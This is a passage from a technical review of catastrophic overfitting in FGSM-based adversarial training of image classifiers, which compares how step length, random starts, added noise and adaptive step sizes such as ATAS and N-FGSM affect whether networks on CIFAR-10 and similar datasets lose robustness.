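| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

Longer steps always do more harm to the PGD-trained network. The collapsed network, however, misclassifies most images after a step of three gray levels but fewer than one in ten after a step of five. Teymourian and colleagues use the term epsilon overfitting for this pattern, in which a network performs well at some step lengths and badly at others. They attribute it to training with a large, fixed step that varies little in direction, which lets the network lower the loss only in the narrow regions the training perturbations reach.

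Two further observations support a link with the training step. Training with a larger budget moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to longer steps, and training with a smaller budget made it sharper. In plots of the loss around images from three datasets, the collapsed networks all had a bump close to the image, followed by a flatter stretch in the FGSM direction. Networks without adversarial training, which are not robust either, showed no consistent pattern. The bump therefore seems to come from the way single-step training fails, rather than from a general lack of robustness.

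The length of the step accounts for only part of FGSM's weakness. Shortening the step from 5/255 to 3/255 makes FGSM much more effective, but it still leaves 38% of the images correctly classified, while PGD with the same 3/255 budget leaves almost none. Choosing the length separately for each image might close some of this gap, but the averages in the table do not show how much, because every image received the same step length.

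### Gradients that turn within the budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient changes between an image and a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the two gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim\mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget. In the ResNet-18 that collapsed around epoch 23, it rose from 0.85 before training to 0.95 by the time of the collapse, then fell to 0.05 within an epoch. In 3,072 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so at 0.05 the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the budget. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped in the same way.

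A slow decline in gradient alignment can be harmless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decrease gradually during FGSM training on ImageNet, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, but robustness did not collapse. PGD training on CIFAR-10 produced a similar gradual decrease.

To find out what makes the gradients change direction, they trained a much smaller network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255. It had one convolutional layer with four filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. This network's robustness collapsed too, and afterwards one filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, the filter's output was negative almost everywhere, so the ReLU set it to zero. Adding a little random noise made nearly half of these outputs positive. The clean and noisy images therefore activated different parts of the network,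 and their gradients were poorly aligned.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. This single filter therefore caused most of the loss of alignment in this network. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

### Curvature rises in two phases

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tracked curvature directly. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction, and averaged it over 100 training images:

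$$\bar{\lambda}_{\max}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell(x_n,y_n;\theta)\big)$$

The main experiment used a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial pattern added to the images of each class, and a budget of 6/255. At first, curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. In the PGD-trained network, it jumped sharply just before epoch 8 and leveled off soon after. In the FGSM-trained network, it shot up around that epoch, as robustness collapsed, and ended about 100 times higher than in the PGD-trained one. On the original CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, curvature rose in the same two phases.

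The first rise also occurred under PGD training, so it cannot be enough to cause a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that networks need some extra curvature to combine different features of the images, and that PGD training limits the increase while FGSM training does not.

The 100-fold difference in the largest eigenvalue is good evidence that the loss surface had become far less linear, but it does not locate a peak on the FGSM path. The second phase reported by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is often taken as evidence that FGSM overshoots. The largest eigenvalue is a poor test of this because overshooting requires downward curvature along the attack direction. If they computed exact second derivatives, their measure also leaves out the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient that can make the loss peak. For example, making every logit six times steeper while keeping the probabilities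 the same would increase the curvature 36-fold without adding any jumps.

They also found that FGSM's perturbations partly targeted the artificial patterns before the collapse. Afterward, the network relied almost entirely on these patterns, but the perturbations had become noisy and no longer lined up with them. A shorter step in one of these new directions would still miss the features the network used most.

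### How much warning there is

The gradient begins to turn shortly before accuracy changes. Teymourian and colleagues measured this with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient that determines the attack and the gradient at the attacked image:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta),\;\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta+\delta,y;\theta)\big)$$

Here η is the random start and δ is the FGSM step taken from it. Gradient alignment compares the loss gradients at the image and at a random point, whereas PertAlign compares those at the two ends of the attack step. PertAlign is usually lower in a network that has not collapsed, because the loss tends to curve more in adversarial directions than in random ones. After a collapse both are near zero, which suggests that the loss has become irregular in nearly every direction.

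In one run of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign started to drop at about batch 3,775. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged about 50 batches later, or about an eighth of an epoch with batches of 128 images. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign, although Teymourian and colleagues describe PertAlign as an earlier signal than other measures. ELLE also began to rise at that point. It measures nonlinearity by comparing the loss at a point between two noisy copies of an image with the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the two copies. The advantage of PertAlign is that it takes little extra computation, since training already produces almost everything needed to calculate it.

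Pan found a longer warning in the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack, measured every 50 batches in three runs of plain FGSM training. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy then collapsed within about 75 batches. However, Pan's curves are smoothed, which can make a sudden fall look like a gradual one that began earlier. In the separate series with checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint. The usual length of the warning is therefore uncertain.

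Pan also looked for earlier warning signs. In the last 3,000 batches before the cliff, the variance of the cosine rose by a factor of 150 to 280 in two runs, and successive measurements became more strongly correlated. Pan identifies this as critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A steady decline in the cosine could also raise both statistics, unless Pan removed the trend first. Similar statistics computed once per epoch gave a warning in only 3 of 11 runs that collapsed. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better as a warning, because healthy runs also had gaps of 15 points.

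A network can lose robustness even when the cosine stays high. In one run of a different single-step method, the cosine on validation images stayed at 0.85 until the end of training, and PGD-10 accuracy on those images was 59%. On the test images, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack had fallen to 25.6%. Pan attributes this to the network memorizing the validation data.

During the collapse, the network loses robustness on different images at different times. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through a collapse, using the same PGD starting noise every time, and recorded when the network lost robustness on each image for at least three consecutive checkpoints. For 16% of the initially robust images, this happened at least 100 batches earlier than for the median image. The correct class tended to have a smaller lead over the next most likely class on these images, with a median logit gap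 of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the other images. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### A collapse batch by batch

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) give the most detailed record of what happens along the FGSM path. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and its robustness collapsed at epoch 13. When measured once per epoch, the change looks like a simple problem with step length. At epochs 12 and 13, longer FGSM steps reduced accuracy more. At epochs 14 and 15, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6 gray levels, and rose as the step became longer.

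Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then returned to the network from epoch 12 and trained it for another four epochs of 196 batches each, taking measurements by batch. They tracked accuracy under PGD-10 and under FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length. They also ran DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as linear, moves to where the boundary should be, and repeats from there if the prediction has not changed. It needs only one iteration if the boundary is linear, so the number of iterations indicates how irregular the boundary is.

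For the first 140 batches, the network remained robust, and short FGSM steps did less harm than long ones.

Between batches 140 and 392, a little over one epoch, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy against FGSM rose to nearly the same level for all three step lengths, so FGSM had become ineffective whether the step was long or short. The loss of robustness therefore did not begin with short FGSM steps becoming stronger than long ones. DeepFool needed more iterations but found smaller perturbations, which shows that the decision boundary had become more irregular and had moved closer to the images, although FGSM was not finding it.

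Accuracy under the 20% step started to fall only after batch 392, when PGD-10 accuracy was already zero. The ℓ2 norm of the input gradient also rose quickly in this period. Short steps now did more harm than long ones, as the measurements at epochs 14 and 15 had shown.

Plots of the decision boundary around an image show the same sequence. At batch 60, a long FGSM step changed the prediction. At batches 240 and 360, no step in the FGSM direction changed it. At batch 780, a short step worked better than a long one, because the model had begun to correctly classify a region around the end of the full step.

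Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found a collapse in which the training perturbations shrank until they were too weak to be useful, rather than becoming too long. They trained another network with a single iteration of DeepFool, adapted to the same kind of budget as FGSM. DeepFool adjusts its step length for each image by estimating the distance to the decision boundary and moving slightly beyond it. Robustness still began to decline at about epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Longer perturbations continued to do more harm than shorter ones in both the DeepFool and FGSM directions.

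This comes close to a counterexample that would count strongly against the feedback hypothesis, which would be a collapsed network in which the full FGSM step is still the strongest attack on its path. Overshooting is evidently not necessary for every collapse in single-step training. But it could still be what makes plain FGSM training fail, because this network did not train on full FGSM steps, and its training attack still ended up the wrong length, in this case too short. The experiment does show that adapting the step length to each image is not always enough to prevent a collapse.

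### Does direction fail before length?

Kim and colleagues state that the problem with single-step training is "a fixed magnitude of the perturbation, not the direction of the attack". Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results from the second stage, when robustness was disappearing, suggest the opposite. Shortening the FGSM step to 60% or 20% of its length would not have made the attack effective again, but PGD succeeded by moving in other directions.

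The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because the groups measured different things. If the network misclassified every image over a tenth of its FGSM path, but in a different place for each image, accuracy would be about 90% at any fixed step length. Distortion would still be 100%, because every path contains an error. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's curves would look much the same whether FGSM had the wrong direction or needed a different length for each image. Kim and colleagues also trained with a random start and measured training images, so the two networks may have failed in somewhat different ways.

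Other measurements favor direction more clearly. If the step were only too long, with all entries of the gradient shrinking together and changing sign at the peak, the gradient at the end of the step would point exactly opposite to the gradient at the start. PertAlign would fall toward −1. It fell to about 0 instead, which is the value for unrelated directions. (An average of 0 could also come from a mixture of images near 1 and images near −1, but gradient alignment, which uses random noise instead of the attack step, fell to nearly 0 as well.)

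In the run where PertAlign dropped at batch 3,775, Teymourian and colleagues found that abnormal examples, those whose loss the attack lowers, increased in number only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged. The gradients had already changed direction by then, so overshooting severe enough to lower the loss seems to follow that change, at least in that run.

The cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations is harder to interpret, because a low value could mean either that FGSM has the wrong direction or that PGD's steps are too coarse to find a peak very close to the image. If the loss peaks 1.6 gray levels away and PGD moves two levels at a time, PGD will cross the peak, turn around and cross it again. The direction of its final perturbation may then depend mostly on the random start, so overshooting alone could lower the cosine.

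Mild overshooting may also begin before any of these measurements can detect it. The loss can peak partway along the path while the network still classifies the image correctly there, so neither accuracy nor distortion changes. Teymourian and colleagues describe such a surface around one image a few weight updates before a collapse, with a nonlinear region between the clean and attacked images that did not yet cause an error. The step would still raise the loss, so the example would not count as abnormal either.

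Determining whether the step's length or its direction fails first would require comparing, batch by batch, the highest loss on each image's FGSM path with the highest loss that a strong multi-step attack finds. If length failed first, the highest-loss point on the path would remain almost as harmful as the multi-step attack even after the full step had become weak. If direction failed first, the whole path would become harmless while the multi-step attack stayed strong. The existing evidence makes it unlikely that length is the only problem, and Kim and colleagues' dismissal of direction is too strong. But the evidence doesn't show whether a slightly overlong step started the collapse.

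### What timing can show about cause

Distortion and lost robustness agree partly by definition. An image adds to distortion only if some perturbation within the budget fools the network, so high distortion implies low robustness, whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues' result is informative because it shows that many of the errors were on the FGSM path itself, when PGD could have found all of them in other directions.

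In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, short steps became the most harmful only after PGD-10 accuracy had reached zero, so this reversal did not cause the initial loss of robustness. The surge in the gradient norm also came too late to be the cause. Both changes may help explain why a collapsed network rarely recovers, because FGSM training keeps using full steps that no longer expose the network's errors.

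It is harder to show that an earlier change is a cause. The cosine changes whenever the gradient turns, but accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary. If one gradual change in the weights both turned the gradients and moved the boundary, the cosine would fall immediately, while accuracy would fall only once the boundary had moved farther than the images' margins. The fall in the cosine would then be a useful warning but not a cause. Pan's finding that images with small margins fail first is consistent with this explanation.

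The distortion and the loss of robustness could also share a cause, such as the weight drift that Pan proposes or the network's preference for certain features, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider the root of the problem. In Kim and colleagues' run, distortion and robustness also changed together during the recovery, but a shared cause would produce that too.

Pan found that adding measurements within an epoch changed which runs collapsed, because it changed the sequence of random numbers used in training. If a researcher repeats a collapsed run with more measurements, the collapse may therefore not recur.

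Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that observation alone cannot identify the mechanism, and that researchers need to induce a collapse where it would not otherwise occur. For step length, the corresponding experiment is to lengthen or shorten the FGSM step without changing how its direction is chosen, and see whether the network still collapses.

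## Experiments that change the length of the step

Plain FGSM is the simplest way to test whether length matters, because researchers can change the step size without changing the rule for choosing the direction. A random start makes the test harder, because the noise changes both the perturbation's length and its direction. Several groups have therefore designed training attacks that vary the direction while keeping the length roughly constant.

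### One gray level less

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255, while keeping the test budget at 8/255. With early stopping, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts rose from 36.35% to 45.35%, averaged over five seeds. FGSM-RS with its recommended step of 10/255 reached 45.60%, so shortening the step helped almost as much as adding a random start.

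This does not show that the shorter step prevented the collapse. Without a random start, the budget has no effect on plain FGSM training, so training with a step of 7/255 is the same as training for a budget of 7/255. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained without early stopping, plain FGSM worked only up to 6/255. So some of the runs at 7/255 probably collapsed too, and early stopping saved a checkpoint from before the collapse. A later collapse would be enough to explain the gain, because the network would get more useful training first.

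### How a random start shortens the perturbation

It may seem odd that FGSM-RS with a step of ten gray levels should match plain FGSM with a step of seven. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain it with a lemma about the expected ℓ2 length of an FGSM-RS perturbation. For d pixel values and a step size α between 0 and 2ε,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\|\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM\text{-}RS}}\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

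The expression under the second root is the mean squared change of a single pixel. If the budget is 8 levels, the step is 10 and the pixel's gradient is positive, the noise lies between −8 and 8, so noise plus step lies between 2 and 18. Clipping reduces anything above 8 to 8. The pixel's change is therefore exactly 8 whenever the noise is above −2, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise the change lies between 2 and 8, with a mean square of 28. The overall mean square is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5, and its root is 7.1 levels. This matches the formula, which gives a length of 0.888 ε√d for α = 1.25ε, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM.

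The calculation assumes that a pixel's noise is independent of the sign of its gradient, which is only approximately true because FGSM-RS computes the gradient at the noisy image. Even without this assumption, a random start can't make the perturbation longer than the full FGSM step, because clipping limits each pixel's change to ε and the full step already changes every pixel by ε.

At α = 2ε the shortening disappears, because the step moves every pixel to the edge of the budget regardless of the noise. Wong and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM-RS, and their networks reached 44.01% robust accuracy with a step of 8/255 but 0.00% with 16/255, which is 2ε. Early stopping raised the accuracy at 16/255 to 40.38%, only slightly more than plain FGSM reached with early stopping.

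Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the randomness is not important in itself and that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Their own results suggest that length is not the only factor. Without early stopping, FGSM-RS with α = 1.25ε worked up to a budget of 9/255. By the lemma, its perturbations at that budget have an average length of about 0.888 × 9 = 8.0 levels per pixel. The full FGSM step at 8/255 has the same length, but it led to a collapse.

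### Steps from 1/255 to 8/255

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli varied the step of plain FGSM over the whole range, again on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies of the final networks, without early stopping:

| FGSM step | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD (50 steps, 10 restarts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.21% | 20.13% |
| 2/255 | 92.22% | 29.64% |
| 3/255 | 90.71% | 33.36% |
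| 4/255 | 89.67% | 35.16% |
| 5/255 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
| 6/255 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 7/255 | 90.27% | 0.03% |
| 8/255 | 89.78% | 0.00% |

Robust accuracy improves with each 1/255 added to the step up to 5/255, and is almost zero from 6/255 on. Clean accuracy jumps at the same point, because a network that FGSM can no longer fool loses little clean accuracy by resisting it. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) similarly found that a step of 4/255 did not cause a collapse, and that larger steps without a random start made one more likely.

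The limit is lower here than in the experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, where plain FGSM still worked at 6/255 and gave good results at 7/255 with early stopping. This is probably mainly because training was longer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The figures in the table come from the end of the run, so they would reflect a collapse at epoch 60, which a 30-epoch run would be too short to reach.

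FGSM-RS can also collapse late in training, so a step length that is safe in a short run may fail in a longer one. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM-RS collapsed after around 15,000 batches. A 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch would end before that, after about 11,700. On the 200-epoch schedule, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM-RS with a budget of 8/255 collapsed whenever the step exceeded the budget, which rules out the 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommend.

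A short step avoids catastrophic overfitting but lowers robust accuracy, because training leaves out many of the perturbations allowed at test time. With a step of 1/255, robust accuracy was only 20.13%. Increasing the step from 1/255 to 2/255 added 9.5 points, while increasing it from 4/255 to 5/255 added only 1.2.

The shorter step lowers robust accuracy less than the 36.38% at 5/255 suggests, because 200 epochs also leave time for robust overfitting, a slow decline that affects PGD training too. In another of their experiments, a network that never collapsed had 43.8% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 36.4% at the end. The gap between 36.38% and the 45.35% of the early-stopped networks at 7/255 is therefore partly due to the training schedule.

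These experiments are good evidence that step length affects whether and when FGSM training collapses. They are weaker evidence that overshooting is the reason, because a shorter step also limits errors in direction and weakens the attack, and either effect could delay the collapse.

### Full-length perturbations from PGD

If long perturbations were harmful in themselves, they should also cause a collapse when a better attack chooses their direction. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion tests this, although they designed it for another purpose. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps because it spreads the training perturbations through the whole budget region. Plain FGSM reaches only the region's corners, where every pixel has changed by exactly ε.

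To test the suggestion, they trained with PGD-10 but moved each finished perturbation to a corner. In the three-pixel example, a PGD perturbation of (+8, −8, −3) would become (+8, −8, −8). This has the same length as the FGSM perturbation (+8, −8, +8) and differs from it only in the sign of the third entry. These networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM. The difference between the two PGD versions is within the variation between seeds.

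So a network can train only on full-length perturbations and remain robust. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Kim and colleagues that the fixed magnitude causes catastrophic overfitting, because the corner perturbations had a fixed magnitude too. They differed from FGSM's perturbations in their signs, which PGD chose after computing gradients at several points instead of one.

Single-step training does not need perturbations that fill the interior of the region either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli replaced the uniform noise of FGSM-RS with noise of exactly −ε or +ε for each pixel, and used a step of 1.5ε. After clipping, each pixel could change only by ±ε or ±ε/2. The best checkpoint reached 42.72%, compared with 42.69% for ordinary FGSM-RS.

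### Magnified perturbations

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tested the claim that FGSM-RS works because its perturbations are shorter. They computed an FGSM-RS perturbation in the usual way and then stretched it to the ℓ2 length of the full FGSM step:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{magnified}}=\frac{\|\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}\|_2}{\|\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM\text{-}RS}}\|_2}\;\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM\text{-}RS}}$$

At a budget of 8/255, networks trained on these perturbations did not collapse if the original step was at most 0.75ε. With a step of ε, robust accuracy fell to 10.09% by the end of training, and with plain FGSM it ended at zero. At 12/255, networks collapsed with a step of 0.75ε but not with 0.25ε or 0.5ε. Whether training collapsed therefore depended on the step that had produced the perturbations, even when their lengths were identical.

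When the original step is smaller, the stretched perturbation is closer to the random noise and further from the signs of the gradient. Much of its length is then harmless, and the network learns less from it. At 8/255, the best checkpoint reached 34.05% with a step of 0.25ε and 43.8% with a step of 0.75ε.

Noise appears to make a longer movement along the gradient safe, though length might still be the cause if only the part of the perturbation that follows the gradient's signs counts. Under the same independence assumption as in the lemma, an FGSM-RS perturbation moves each pixel by α − α²/(4ε) on average in the direction of its gradient's sign. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 0.75ε, this average becomes 6.6 levels after stretching. That is less than the 8 levels of plain FGSM's full step, but more than the 6 levels at which plain FGSM collapsed on the same schedule.

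### Noise in the wrong place

FGSM-RS uses its noise twice, to set the point where it computes the gradient and as the start of the perturbation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli separated the two uses by drawing two independent noise vectors, η₁ and η₂:

$$\delta=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big[\eta_1+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+(1-t)\,\eta_1+t\,\eta_2,\;y;\,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

When t = 0, this is ordinary FGSM-RS, which did not collapse in the runs with a budget and step of 8/255. As t grows, the gradient comes from a point farther from where the step begins. The larger t was, the earlier the network collapsed.

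The experiment was meant to test whether more varied perturbations prevent a collapse. They don't seem to, since two perturbations of the same image differed about as much for every t until the collapse began. The expected length of the perturbations should also be about the same for every t, because each pixel's change is still uniform noise plus a step of α, clipped to the budget. The main thing that changed was whether the gradient was computed at the starting point of the step.

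Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also report that FGSM-RS training fails if they remove the noise from either the gradient computation or the perturbation. When the attack computes the gradient at the clean image and adds noise only afterward, the perturbation is as short as the lemma predicts but training still fails, so shortening a perturbation by adding noise to it is not enough to prevent the failure.

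### Perturbations that leave the budget

In FGSM-RS, clipping partly undoes the gradient step. Suppose the noise has moved a pixel up by 6 levels and the gradient is positive. A step of 8 would take the change to 14, but clipping cuts it to the budget of 8, so the step adds only 2 levels to the noise. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the clipping so that the perturbation would follow the gradient's signs as far as possible. With α = ε, a pixel can change by up to twice the budget during training, although the test attack still stays within the budget.

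Longer perturbations made a collapse less likely. On the same schedule, FGSM-RS worked up to a budget of 8/255, while the version without clipping, whose perturbations are longer, worked up to 11/255. At 8/255, the best checkpoints without clipping averaged 47.56% robust accuracy over five seeds, compared with 43.57% for ordinary FGSM-RS and 50.14% for PGD-10 training.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, took the idea further with a method they call N-FGSM. They treat the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the training image that comes before the attack and has nothing to do with the budget. The attack then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image, with no clipping to the budget:

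$$x_{\mathrm{N\text{-}FGSM}}=x+\eta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,\,y;\,\theta)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}\big([-k,k]^d\big)$$

By default, N-FGSM uses a step α equal to ε and a noise limit k of 2ε. If the noise and gradient signs are independent, the mean squared change of a pixel is k²/3 + α², so the root-mean-square change is 1.53ε. At ε = 8/255 that is 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM and 7.1/255 for FGSM-RS with its recommended step. De Jorge and colleagues point out that this contradicts Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation, since the longest of the three perturbations is the one that avoids the collapse. At ε = 10/255, N-FGSM kept 41.56% robust accuracy, while FGSM-RS fell to zero.

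De Jorge and colleagues tested whether the extra length alone helps. They raised α without adding noise, which is plain FGSM with a step beyond the budget, and robust accuracy was zero even for large steps. Training on noisy images without an FGSM step also gave no significant robustness to larger attacks.

The length of the gradient step still matters in N-FGSM. With noise magnitude k = ε and a budget of 8/255, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Steps this long needed more noise, so the noise raised the limit on step length but did not remove it.

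The default setting of N-FGSM does not work everywhere. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to 4ε for the larger WideResNet network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255. For the same network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a shorter step worked better than more noise at the largest budgets. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, compared with 35.54% for their own adaptive method.

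On ImageNet, even the benefit of a random start is uncertain. With a budget of 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM collapse to 0.08% while FGSM-RS kept 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the reverse at the same budget: FGSM-RS lost its robustness after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat the run with other seeds because of the computation required. Their result is hard to reconcile with their own explanation, since FGSM-RS failed despite its shorter perturbations.

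### No single safe length

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used the same network, dataset and training schedule across their experiments, so their limits are easier to compare than limits from different groups. The table lists some of their settings with two measures of length in gray levels, calculated from the formulas above. The first is the root-mean-square change of a pixel, which is proportional to ℓ2 length. The second is the average movement in the direction of the gradient's signs.

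| Training attack | Typical change per pixel | Movement along the gradient's signs | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, α = 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | no |
| Plain FGSM, α = 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | yes |
| FGSM-RS, ε = 8, α = 8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | no |
| FGSM-RS, ε = 16, α = 8 | 10.6 | 7.0 | no |
| Magnified, ε = 8, α = 6 | 8.0 | 6.6 | no |
| Magnified, ε = 12, α = 6 | 12.0 | 7.9 | no |
| Magnified, ε = 12, α = 9 | 12.0 | 9.9 | yes |
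| FGSM-RS without clipping, ε = 11, α = 11 | 12.7 | 11.0 | no |

Neither measure predicts which networks collapse. Plain FGSM with a step of 6 levels and FGSM-RS with a budget of 8 move the pixels equally far along the gradient's signs, but only plain FGSM collapsed. The magnified attack also failed, while the attack without clipping did not, even though it is longer by both measures. One difference is that the attack without clipping moves in a straight line from the point where it computed the gradient, whereas clipping and stretching move the perturbation off that line. This fits the experiment with two noise vectors, in which training failed sooner when the gradient was computed at a different point from where the step began.

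Lengthening the step in plain FGSM, FGSM-RS or N-FGSM eventually causes a collapse, so the length clearly affects when one begins. But a long perturbation is safe if PGD gives it good signs, or if enough noise is added before the step. A perturbation can also fail without being too long, as happened in one-step DeepFool training when the perturbations shrank. Direction matters too, which agrees with Pan's measurements, where the FGSM direction drifted away from the PGD direction before robustness fell.

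These controls rule out a fixed limit in gray levels, but overshooting could still explain the collapse. A step overshoots when it goes past the point where the loss peaks, and training with noise may move that peak further away. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around an image at the end of training and found a distorted surface for plain FGSM and FGSM-RS but a nearly linear one for N-FGSM. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss. A step of 11 levels could then stop short of the peak in a network trained with noise, while a step of 6 overshoots it in a network trained without noise. The plots cannot confirm this, because a network that avoided collapse for any reason would probably have a smoother loss than one that collapsed. If the peak does move, no step length chosen in advance will suit every network and dataset, and an adaptive method has to infer the right length from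 the network itself.

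## Methods that scale the perturbation by gradient size

The size of the input gradient takes the least extra computation to use as a guide to the right step length, because FGSM already computes the gradient. But FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs, so it moves every image equally far, whether the loss is steep or almost flat, and every pixel within an image equally far, however little the loss depends on it. ATAS restores the differences between images by giving each one its own step size. ZeroGrad and ℓp-FGSM restore some of the differences between pixels.

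### Images with large gradients

Huang, Fan and colleagues proposed adversarial training with adaptive step size (ATAS) in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, after finding that some training images cause collapse more readily than others. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS for 30 epochs, using a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, and saw no collapse. For each training image, they averaged the ℓ2 norm of the gradient at the noisy starting point over all epochs. They then trained new networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with either the smallest or the largest norms, keeping the number of weight updates the same.

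None of these networks collapsed with a step of 10/255, but as the step grew, those trained on large-norm images collapsed first. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with ATTA, a single-step method by Zheng and colleagues (2020) that starts each attack from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch. With a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255, PGD-10 accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three large-norm groups and none of the small-norm groups.

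Each group contained the ten classes in nearly equal numbers, so the mix of classes cannot explain the result, but how hard the images are to classify might. With two classes, the norm of the loss gradient equals the norm of the margin gradient multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class. If the margin is equally steep for two images, and the network assigns the correct class a probability of 90% for one and 99% for the other, the first image's gradient is ten times larger. Sorting images by gradient norm therefore partly sorts them by difficulty. Pan likewise found that a network loses robustness first on images with small margins.

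Easy images also produce small weight updates, because the gradient with respect to the weights contains the same factor. A network trained only on easy images may therefore have changed less over the same number of updates and had less opportunity to collapse. The experiment shows that long steps are riskier on images with large gradient norms, but it doesn't separate the effect of gradient size from that of image difficulty.

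### The ATAS rule

ATAS keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient norm and shortens the step as that average grows. In epoch j,

$$v_j=\beta\,v_{j-1}+(1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_j}}$$

The constant c stops the step from becoming very long when the gradient is close to zero. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues set c = 0.01 and chose γ so that the longest possible step, γ/c, is 16/255, twice the usual budget. An image whose gradient norm stays at 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one whose norm stays at 0.03 gets 4/255. With β = 0.5, the current epoch counts for half of the average, the previous one for a quarter, and so on.

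These norms are surprisingly small. With a norm of 0.03, a full step could raise a linear loss by at most 0.05. The norms are probably small because the loss is averaged over a batch of 128 images, which divides each image's gradient by 128. If so, c would need to change with the batch size.

If each attack starts from fresh noise and takes a short step, the noise determines most of the perturbation. To avoid this, ATAS starts each attack from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch, as ATTA does. A pixel that starts at −8 levels can then reach +8 in four epochs of four-level steps, much as it would in a PGD attack, although the weights change between steps. ATAS clears the saved perturbations every few epochs. It needs no gradients beyond those that FGSM training already computes.

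### Accuracy and step length

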